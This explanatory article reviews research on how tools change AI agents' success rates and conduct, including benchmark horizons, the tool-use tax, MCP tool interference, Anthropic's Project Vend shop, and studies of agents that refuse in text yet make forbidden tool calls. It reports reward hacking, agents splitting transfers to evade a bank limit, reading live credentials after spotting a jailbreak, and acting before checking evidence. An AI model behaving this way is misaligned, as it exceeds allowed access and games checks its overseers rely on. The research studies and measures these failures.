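In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue against forecasts based on METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the horizon that benchmarks would predict for the companies' models was 33 times the one OpenAI observed and 41 times the one Google observed. Naam also put the predicted 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that in practice the companies' agents reached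 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum, one of which concerns the benchmark side of the comparison. Naam estimated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, instead of using METR's measurements of them. Any error in converting the index to horizons would also make the ratios wrong.

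Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. A lead could matter for forecasts about the best models anywhere, but not for the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's model with a prediction for that same model. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released similarly detailed data, so outsiders cannot check whether it is far ahead.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that no agent or person could deliver, and METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite. Like broken test tasks, impossible requests distort horizons most at high success rates. The agent in the earlier worked example has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. If 15% of requests are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to about 5 minutes. If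 19% are impossible, that horizon falls to about 45 seconds, 32 times shorter than the original 24 minutes. This gap is almost as large as the one Naam found at OpenAI, even though the agent's ability has not changed. The calculation shows that a ratio at 80% success is a fragile measure of the gap, but it does not refute Naam, because nobody has published the true share of impossible requests. The gap is still large at 50% success.

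None of these figures isolates an effect of tools. OpenAI's researchers work with internal systems that METR's tasks do not include, but they also rely on knowledge of large existing projects, choose what to hand over, and may describe a task in a sentence where METR would write a page. The scoring also differs. A gap of 10 or 30 times could come mostly from unclear requests and missing context, and very little from tools. Whatever the cause, the company data are good evidence against using a benchmark horizon as a forecast for a workplace.

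### Equal horizons, different harm

A time horizon is calculated from successes and failures, so it contains almost no information about how an agent behaved along the way. The main exception is reward hacking, because METR has to decide how to score it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours under METR's standard method, which counts flagged runs as failures, 71 hours with those runs left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also warned that the prompt, the wording of the task and the scaffold can change how often a model engages in reward hacking.

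Other misconduct usually doesn't affect the score. Suppose two agents fix the same bug and both repairs pass the tests. One edits only the faulty file. The other also deletes a folder it did not recognise and copies a password it came across into a log. Both are marked as successful, and if their results match on every other task, their time horizons will be identical. In a self-contained test, the folder may contain nothing of value and nobody may read the log, so the second agent's behaviour would first cause real damage when someone connected it to a live system.

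## What an added tool does to success: new tasks and new errors

A new tool may let an agent complete tasks that it always failed before, because the tool supplies something the model lacks. Some tools supply information, such as today's share price or a customer's file. A calculator multiplies long numbers exactly, while a model doing it in text sometimes makes mistakes. A notes file gives the agent a memory that outlasts its context window. Other tools let the agent change something, such as a booking or an account balance.

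With each new tool, the agent can also make new errors. It may call the tool when it should not, fail to call it when it should, or misread the tool's output.

### How one tool can turn failure into success

Suppose an agent has to find a customer's order, work out the refund and then pay it. It finds the order 90% of the time and calculates correctly 80% of the time, but it has no tool for making payments. Its chance of finishing the job is

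0.9 × 0.8 × 0 = 0

Its owner then adds a payment tool, which the agent uses correctly 70% of the time:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

With the added tool, the agent goes from never succeeding at the task to succeeding about half the time. The task would take a person the same few minutes either way, so a time horizon measured with the old tools doesn't predict the improvement.

Multiplying the three rates assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If the same confusing orders cause failures at every step, overall success could be as high as 70%. If the failures always fall on different jobs, it could be as low as 40%. The starting figure of zero doesn't depend on this assumption, because an agent that cannot pay will never complete a refund. The calculation also leaves out retries, which would help an agent that notices its mistakes.

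How much a tool adds depends on the agent's other abilities. If the agent already had a clumsy way to pay that worked half the time, the same tool would raise its success only from 36% to 50%. If the agent also had no access to the order database, the payment tool alone would add nothing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), which brings together 27 papers on agent failures, found across the literature that good success rates on separate steps can still give a poor overall result.

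### With and without tools on the same exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, some with images. Developers often report two scores on it, one with tools and one without. Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026), scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a summary page titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*. With tools, the model made about 18% fewer errors overall.

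"With tools" meant that the model could search the web, fetch pages and run code. The scaffold also condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which let the model work through up to 3 million tokens per question. The 7.9-point gain came from all of this combined, and it is impossible to tell from the two scores how much of it came from search.

The scores with and without tools have to come from the same model. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, which draws on Anthropic's table, gives a score of 59.0% without tools for Claude Fable 5, a later model. Comparing that with Mythos Preview's 64.7% with tools would make the tools seem to add less than 6 points, because the later model scores higher without tools than Mythos Preview does.

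An agent that can search the web may find the answers to any public benchmark. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. At the mildest level, the search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number. At the next, the agent finds the question's context, such as the article it was based on, and has far less left to work out. At the most serious, the agent finds the answer itself. A single attempt can involve more than one level.

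To guard against this, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, both in search results and when the model tried to open a page. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed every transcript for answers that seemed to come from such sources, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. A blocklist covers only the pages its compilers know about, so 64.7% may still be a little too high. But the model may have been able to work out some of the answers marked wrong without those sources.

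*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) measured how often a web search turns up the answers to exam questions. It searched the web for the start of each of 513 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, and collected the text shown for the top five results. That text contained the correct answer for 25.3% of the questions. Many of those pages were probably ordinary ones that happened to contain the fact, and finding such pages is what a search tool is for. A stricter test, which also required a good part of the question's own wording, flagged 13.8%. That is the better estimate of how many questions had leaked, though the figure could be quite different for a newer exam.

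### The tool-use tax

Even a tool that works perfectly can lower an agent's success rate, because the agent has to follow a procedure to use it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this cost the tool-use tax. They tested three fairly small models on school mathematics problems, with a calculator as the only tool. To most of the problems they added sentences that were on topic but no help in finding the answer. Each model worked under four conditions:

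1. Plain reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and answers, without tools.
2. Tool format. The prompt follows the strict format used for tool calls but offers no tools.
3. Dummy tool. The model can call the calculator but gets back a placeholder.
4. Working tool. The calculator returns real results.

Every condition adds one element to the one before, so the total effect of the tool splits into three parts:

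accuracy with working tool − accuracy with plain reasoning = effect of format + effect of calling protocol + effect of execution

| Model | Plain reasoning | Format | Protocol | Execution | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | 75.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | 76.6% |

All three models did worse with a calculator than without one. The most common failure was making too few successful calculator calls to complete the calculation. The calculator's real results helped, but mostly on problems the models could already solve. Of the problems a model solved with the working calculator but failed with the dummy calculator, it had solved 90% to 95% by reasoning alone.

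The protocol figures probably overstate the harm done by the procedure alone. A dummy calculator returns a placeholder, which may mislead a model that expects a number. If so, part of the measured gain from execution comes from removing the misleading placeholder. The overall loss of 14 to 33 points does not depend on how the effects of procedure and execution are separated.

On the original problems, which lacked the distracting sentences, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% by plain reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator. This gap was slightly wider than on the altered problems, so the distracting sentences did not cause the loss. The model also had trouble handling the calculator's result. When Zhang and colleagues rigged the calculator to return the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.2%, less than it did without the tool.

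Part of the performance lost by adding a tool can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program that decides, when the agent is about to finish, whether to make it take another step with the tool. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on a held-out set of problems from 50.6% to 69.1%, and adding a reflection step after each calculation raised it to 74.9%. The larger models gained much less.

School arithmetic is about the worst case for adding a calculator, because the models hardly need one. With tools to search and read text, the same models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points on questions that required combining facts from several passages. A far stronger model gained almost 8 points from its tools on Humanity's Last Exam. The losses are therefore not a reason to avoid tools in general, but a developer who adds one to an agent that was already doing well should check that success has not fallen.

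A tool's effect on success may change with the next model. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, while Fable 5 won it with a minimal, vision-only setup. Other tools become more valuable as models improve. In the card game Slay the Spire, saved notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as they improved the play of Opus 4.8, an older model.

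### Long lists of tools

A tool can also do harm without being called, by making other tools harder to use. Microsoft researchers call it tool-space interference when adding an otherwise reasonable tool or agent lowers performance on the whole task. Easterbrook and Payne explain in *Tool-space Interference* that a company that builds a whole agent can adjust its tools and prompts until they work well together. But when users can plug in MCP servers from any supplier, nobody has tested the combination.

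In the summer of 2025 Payne and colleagues ran an automatic checking program on 1,470 MCP servers from public registries. They identified several common causes of interference:

- Clashing names. Model providers reject a request in which two tools have the same name, and MCP had no formal rule for avoiding this. Near-duplicates such as "search", "web_search" and "google_search" get through but can confuse the agent.
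- Too many tools. OpenAI's interface accepted at most 128 tools, and its documentation recommended keeping well below 20. Many servers had more than 20 on their own.
- Overlong results. Some tools returned more than 128,000 tokens in one response, enough to overflow the whole context window of a model like GPT-4o.
- Descriptions written for another model. OpenAI advised including examples of tool calls for its chat models and leaving them out for its reasoning models, but a server generally does not know which model will read its descriptions.

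The survey examined servers, so it shows that these conditions are common but not how many tasks agents fail because of them. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for that. It uses a simulated office of 315 tools, including apps for messaging, shopping, flights and shares. Many of the tools depend on one another. To send a message, an agent may first have to look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact. The hardest of the 47 tasks require more than 30 different tools and 60 calls.

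The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55% of the tasks. Three volunteers who typed the same tool calls completed 94%. A task counted as complete only if the agent made every required change and no others. This rule explains much of the low score, since Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of the required changes.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of irrelevant tools for four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse once the list passed 300 tools, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected. Long lists of irrelevant tools therefore seem to be a smaller problem for newer models, although 47 tasks are too few to detect a modest effect.

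Showing the agent only the tools that look relevant to its task, an obvious remedy for crowding, did much more damage here than the crowding itself.

| Tools shown to the agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 55% | 42% |
| The 60 most similar to the request | 28% | 25% |
| The 30 most similar to the request | 13% | 11% |
| Those found by the agent's own searches | 37% | 26% |

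The search program picks tools whose descriptions resemble the user's request. A request to message a colleague does not mention blocked contacts, so the program is likely to miss the tool for unblocking one. A better search program might narrow the gap, since Li and colleagues used a fairly simple one. Developers have a strong reason to keep improving the search, because the full list of descriptions is about 30,000 tokens long and the scaffold resends it at every step. That adds up to about 360,000 tokens over a task with 11 tool calls.

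### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

To use a tool, an agent has to choose the right one and fill in its arguments, such as a customer number or a date. In the simulated office, strong models almost never got the form of a call wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and the four Claude models made no calls with invented tool names or malformed arguments, while the small Llama-3.1-8B made more than six such calls per task.

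Well-formed calls that failed when the software ran them were more persistent. An agent might look up a user who did not exist or attempt a transaction without the necessary rights. Gemini 3 Flash made 0.7 of these calls per task, close to the human volunteers' 0.5. When it was shown only 30 tools, it made 6.5 per task, perhaps because it kept trying tools whose prerequisites were hidden. These counts miss some wrong choices, because a call to the wrong tool counts as valid if it runs.

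Agents may be worse at reading a tool's result than at calling the tool. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) ran 15,456 test cases with seven models, altering the tools' interfaces, the users' requests, the tools' output or the environment in which the tools ran. Altering the output hurt the agents' performance most.

### Skipped calls, ignored results and invented ones

An agent that never looks up a share price and one that looks it up but reports a different number both give a wrong answer, and most tests would score them the same. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) distinguishes the two failures. In 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, the tool returns a value chosen to differ from the one the model probably remembers from training. If the remembered value appears in the answer, the agent did not use the tool's result. Another 250 tasks provide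 the same tools but require none of them, which reveals agents that make needless calls.

Each task has two stages. The model first decides whether to call a tool. After it receives the result, it writes an answer without making further calls. A rule-based program and two language models then label the outcome by majority vote. The table gives results for six of the 19 models in the main comparison. The first four columns of figures cover the tasks that need a tool, and the last covers those that do not.

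| Model | Used correctly | Call skipped | Result ignored | Output invented | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

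For most of the models, skipping a needed call was by far the most common failure. Once they had a result, they usually used it, and they rarely invented output. The Llama models, by contrast, called tools for almost any question. Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B and made no needless calls. The "skipped" column also includes calls too malformed to run, which may be why the smaller Llama model seems to skip a fifth of the calls it needs even though it makes so many unnecessary ones.

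How often agents ignored a result varied by subject. According to Soni's conference poster, the rule-based program found that the median model ignored a result in 12.2% of finance tasks, compared with 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks. The finance tasks involve share prices and company valuations, for which a model has likely memorized a plausible figure. The 12.2% may be somewhat inflated because the program checks whether the answer contains the expected value and can miss a faithful paraphrase.

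An agent passes Soni's traps by trusting the tool. That is sensible for share prices, because the remembered figure is out of date. But an agent that believed every result would do very well on this test and badly with a faulty tool. The test also allows only one round of calls, so an agent cannot check a surprising value against another source.

### Acting before the evidence is in

When an agent's tools can change things, the order of its steps matters. For example, an agent refunding a duplicate charge should first find the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that the rules allow a refund. An agent that issues the refund before doing this may still happen to send the right amount to the right person, and a test that looks only at the final state will pass it.

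In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), Lin, Cao and colleagues wrote 656 test cases to catch this. For each action, the case lists the facts the agent must establish first, and a program checks them against the record of the agent's tool calls. The facts must concern the right item, so reading the amount of one charge does not establish the amount of another, even if the two are equal. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two scaffolds, for a total of ten combinations.

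Most combinations of model and agent software were right more than 90% of the time when they only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action. They did much worse when they had to investigate and act themselves. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, which had the best overall score, fell from 98% on these judgments to 60% on cases with a single action. Because the two tests used different cases, Lin and colleagues reran three of the combinations on identical cases. Each judged at least 95% of the cases correctly but handled at most 52% correctly when it had to act.

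Agents mostly failed by not investigating enough before they acted or stopped. In single-action cases where the agent tried to act, it acted before gathering the evidence between 37% and 67% of the time, depending on the combination. When it gathered the evidence first, it succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations. In other cases, where the right course was to investigate and then do nothing, agents often stopped before they had established the reason for doing nothing.

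This strict scoring counts some early actions as failures even though they would have turned out to be correct, so the failure rates are not rates of wrong refunds. An early payment may also be a safety failure if company rules forbid it.

To see how much agents rely on what they find, Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from each of 43 single-action cases. The three combinations that tried the altered cases acted less often than before, but still went ahead in 66 of 129 attempts. In 65 of those 66, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the missing record, although in some it may have acted before looking. Agents responded more strongly when a record showed that a condition for the action was not met. The share of attempts in which they acted then fell by 55 to 70 percentage points.

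Warning the agents that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. Surprisingly, the agents acted less often, in only 22 of the 129 attempts, when the requester falsely claimed that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Perhaps the claim drew attention to the missing record.

Li and colleagues saw related behaviour in their simulated office, where agents tended to act as if they were starting from a clean state. In one example, a shopping cart already contained a banana, and the agent added the item it needed and checked out without reviewing the cart, so it bought both. Other agents gave up too soon. GPT-5.1 often treated a temporary error as permanent and abandoned the task. It averaged fewer than three successful calls per task, compared with ten for Gemini 3 Flash, and completed 19% of the tasks.

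Changing the scaffold can replace one of these errors with the other. The model GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of single-action cases in ZCode, the scaffold associated with it. In a plain scaffold that all the models shared, that figure fell to 29%, but the share of cases in which GLM-5.2 never acted rose from 1% to 37%. Its success rate was about 32% in ZCode and 31% in the plain scaffold, so comparing success rates alone would miss the change in errors.

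### A shopkeeper with better tools

Several of these errors occurred in a real business, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent called Claudius in charge of the shop. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, Anthropic employees, over Slack. It had web search, a simulated email tool for ordering goods and asking for help, files for notes and a way to change prices at the checkout.

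Claudius lost money. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without doing any research, even though it had a search tool. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and employees talked it into giving discounts and free goods. Anthropic thought many of these mistakes came from a lack of scaffolding, and that better search and software for tracking customers would help.

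The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), tested this. Claudius got a customer database and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could also use a web browser to compare suppliers and send payment links to collect money before placing an order. It still could not make purchases without a human.

Claudius became reliable at finding goods, pricing them above cost and completing sales, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts among the most effective measures new instructions that made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request. That fits the tungsten cube case, where the first problem was that Claudius skipped a tool call. With the cost display, Claudius no longer even had to remember to look up the cost.

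Claudius was still eager to please. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that another employee had become chief executive of the business. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the model to be helpful. When Anthropic lent the setups to Wall Street Journal reporters, they too found ways to get goods for free.

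A second agent, added as a manager to impose discipline, did not help much. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

Project Vend's profits cannot show how much the new tools contributed, because other things changed at the same time. Anthropic replaced the model with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions, added agents and kept adjusting the setup. The customers changed too, since employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The tools plausibly helped most where Claudius had lacked a fact, such as what an item had cost, and least where a customer was trying to mislead it.

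## How conduct changes when a model can act

A new tool can change how safely an agent behaves as well as how much it gets done. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and most safety tests check only what a model writes. Several research groups have tested whether a model that refuses a request in text will still carry it out when it has a tool for the job, and all found cases in which it did. How often this happens depends on the model, the wording of the request and the format of the tool descriptions.

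### Three explanations

A gap between words and actions could arise in at least three ways:

- Exposure: the model was always disposed to act like this, and a text-only test gave it no chance to. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the tool changes its affordances and leaves its propensities alone.
- Weakened refusal: the tool, or the text that comes with it, dampens whatever inside the model produces refusals.
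- Changed understanding: with tools at hand, the model takes the request for a routine job, or assumes that other software will stop anything improper.

These explanations make different predictions. If exposure is the explanation, the model's internal signs of refusal should look the same with and without tools. If refusal has weakened, those signs should fade when the model has tools, and restoring them should prevent harmful calls. If the model's understanding has changed, rewording the request or the instructions should make a large difference, and the model's written reasoning may show why. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

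### A simulated bank

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, put two models to work in a simulated bank. The bank's rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, received requests to move money under three conditions:

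1. No tools. The model could only reply in text.
2. Permitting. The model had a transfer tool and a tool for writing log files. The bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them through.
3. Blocking. The model had the same tools, but the bank stopped forbidden transfers.

The requests resembled ordinary office work and contained no tricks. Each was either plain or had one of four complications, which made five kinds of request. Testing 50 of each kind on two models under three conditions took 1,500 runs. Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in text, so the table gives only its results with tools.

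| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral 7B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes a large rise in violations, but their design supports a weaker claim. A model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the text-only condition was certain to have none. The fair baseline is how often the model's text proposed breaking the rules. The abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, but the results show text-only violation rates of up to 18% for Mistral. Its violation rate for emergencies was the same with and without tools.

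A chatbot with no transfer tool can also decline because it cannot move money, so some of the refusals in text may have had little to do with the limit.

Llama's 63% on plain requests is also hard to interpret. A weak model may copy the requested amount into the tool call and overlook the rule, so the violation may be partly a capability failure. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Mistral 7B from 2023, so neither is a good guide to current agents.

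The differences between rows are more informative than the overall rise. With the same tools, Mistral kept to the limit on every plain request but broke the rules on 76% of the requests that called the transfer an internal adjustment. Having a transfer tool was therefore not enough to cause violations, and how the model understood the request probably mattered a great deal.

### Attempted and completed violations

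An attempted violation is any forbidden tool call, even if something blocks it, and a completed violation is one that takes effect. On the requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs in the blocking condition and completed one in 41% of runs in the permitting condition. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the bank's controls stopped about half of the unsafe actions.

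That cannot be right, because the 41% comes from the condition in which the bank let forbidden transfers through. Either some transfers failed for another reason or the agent behaved differently in the two conditions. Yu and colleagues' example suggests the agent behaved differently. Asked to move $2,000, it made two transfers of $1,000 when the bank allowed forbidden transfers but tried to send the full amount when the bank blocked them. This is odd, since the prompts were identical and the models ran on a setting meant to remove randomness. It is also unclear how many runs were compared, as the paper gives 50 per condition in one place and 100 in another.

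*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with real software, including a browser, a command line and a chat tool. A language model judged whether the agent had done or tried anything unsafe, and a script checked the final state of the system for damage.

| Model | Unsafe conduct, according to the judge | Damage found by the script |
|---|---|---|
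| o3-mini | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% |

The weaker models left damage about half as often as they behaved unsafely, whereas for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 the two rates are almost equal. Perhaps better agents complete more of the harm they start. But the two rates don't count exactly the same runs, because in about 14% of GPT-5's tasks and 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's, the judge rated the run safe but the script found damage. A test that counts only completed violations would still make o3-mini and GPT-4o look safer than the two newer models, although the judge found them less safe.

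### Refusing and acting in the same run

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models current in February 2026. The models worked as agents in six settings, such as a pharmaceutical company or a law office, with mock tools that returned confidential data. Each setting had seven harmful scenarios. In five, the user tried a known jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and in the other two the user asked directly. The system prompt was neutral, included a safety reminder, or encouraged tool use.

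A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions. The table shows the share of harmful scenarios in which the agent attempted none of these actions.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
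| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Even with the safety reminder, agents made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message in 219 runs. The most extreme case was GPT-5.2 with the prompt that encouraged tool use. It refused in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of them. Under the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in only 7% of the runs where it refused.

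These refusals came after the calls. An agent might open a file, see that it is confidential and decline to pass it on. Opening the file is still a violation if the agent had no right to look, but the agent is not quite refusing and complying at the same time. The agent made only one forbidden call in 167 of the 219 runs, which fits this innocent explanation reasonably well.

Most forbidden calls came with no refusal, so plain compliance was a bigger problem than refusing in words while still making the call. Under the neutral prompt, every model except Claude put private data into its reply in 42% to 57% of runs, while a refusal accompanied a forbidden call in 4% to 21% of runs.

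Cartagena and Teixeira did not run the same requests without tools, so they cannot show that the models would have refused them as chatbots. Their results therefore do not separate exposure from weakened refusal. They do offer some support for changed understanding, because the safety reminder more than doubled GPT-5.2's safe runs. In one record of its reasoning, Claude recognised a jailbreak and decided not to go along with it. It then reasoned that the tools "have their own access controls built in" and tried to read four passwords and keys for live systems. A keyword search classified 87% of Claude's failures as cases like this, where the model notices the risk and acts anyway, though this method is a crude way to classify reasoning.

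Claude's lead in the table is open to dispute. It made no tool calls in 74% of its runs under the neutral prompt, and among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira infer that Claude mostly avoids tools and has no better judgment than the others. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, so leaving out those runs removes many of Claude's successes. The inference is more convincing for DeepSeek, which became safer when the prompt encouraged tool use, because it then made fewer calls of every kind.

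Blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how many runs contained an attempt. The design made this almost certain, because an agent discovered the block only by making a forbidden call, and one such call made the run count as unsafe. But blocking did reduce the share of runs whose reply contained private data, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model.

### The same request as a chat and as a job

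In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison by writing each harmful request in three versions: one for a chatbot, one for an agent with tools, and one for the same agent setup with added pressure on the model. They gave 384 of these sets to each of five open-weight models. The last column of the table is derived from their published rates.

| Model | Refused the chat version | Unsafe call with tools, if it had refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if it had not |
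|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call when it had refused the chat version, so refusals carry over to some extent. For Qwen the difference was small, and a refusal in chat would hardly help predict what it did with tools. Adding pressure raised Qwen's rate from 52% to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35%, but did not raise the rate for the other three models.

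The wording changed along with the tools. The agent versions named the tools to use, while the chat versions did not mention any. A model might respond differently to "use this tool to change the grade" than to a question about changing grades, whether or not it has the tool. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the gap to tool access alone.

They also looked for signs of refusal inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations over harmful requests, subtract the average over harmless ones, and call the result a refusal direction. The further a prompt's activations lie along this direction, the stronger the refusal signal.

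The signal fell with tools in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a weaker signal went with more unsafe calls, as expected if tools weaken refusal. Gupta and colleagues then reset the signal to its level in the chat version to see whether the unsafe calls would stop. This stopped 90% of them in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. When an unsafe call was stopped, the model usually made no tool call at all. Of the calls that the models still made, at least 80% were unsafe.

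Two details weaken the case further. Removing the refusal direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, so in those models it may represent something other than refusal. Llama made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful prompts in the main test but 61% in the resetting experiment, which makes its results hard to rely on. Weakened refusal probably accounts for some of the gap in these models, though much less than the fall in the signal suggests.

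### When training on text carries over to calls

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether teaching a model to refuse in text also affects its tool calls, which it would not do if tool calls bypassed refusal completely. The study used seven small open-weight models, each with one tool that fetched a web page from an address in the request. The user asked the model either to summarise the page or to use it for something harmful, such as making a controlled substance.

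The tool could only read, so a call did no direct damage, but it retrieved material that helped with the harmful request. With no extra safeguards, the models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones, so the harmful purpose made most of them less likely to call the tool. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

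Nawal and colleagues also varied the requests one part at a time. Replacing the requested action, such as "explain how to produce", with a neutral phrase changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average. Replacing the topic changed it by 8 points, and removing a demand for detail changed it by 7. The models seem to respond more to the requested action than to the topic. These edits sometimes made a request less natural as well as less harmful, so the exact figures may not hold for ordinary requests.

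In the training test, each model learned from 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained tool calls. Harmful tool calls still fell by 62 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three models continued to fetch the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. In these models, written refusals and tool calls must depend partly on the same internal processes.

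The other four models gave no clean result. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Llama 3.2 3B became less likely to call the tool for any purpose. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with one recipe, so a better recipe might have worked on more of them.

A model that makes few harmful tool calls can still be unsafe. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, so a test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it the safest of the seven models. But when it did not fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer from memory 65% of the time.

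### How the format of tool descriptions weakens refusal

The best evidence that models refuse less when they can act concerns the text that introduces the tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

The agent's prompt also included a description of its role, instructions for using tools, and the tool specifications. Scaffolds usually write these specifications in JSON, a structured format for exchanging data between programs. Pan and colleagues tested how well the refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones as the prompt grew. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

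| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for tool use added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications added in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
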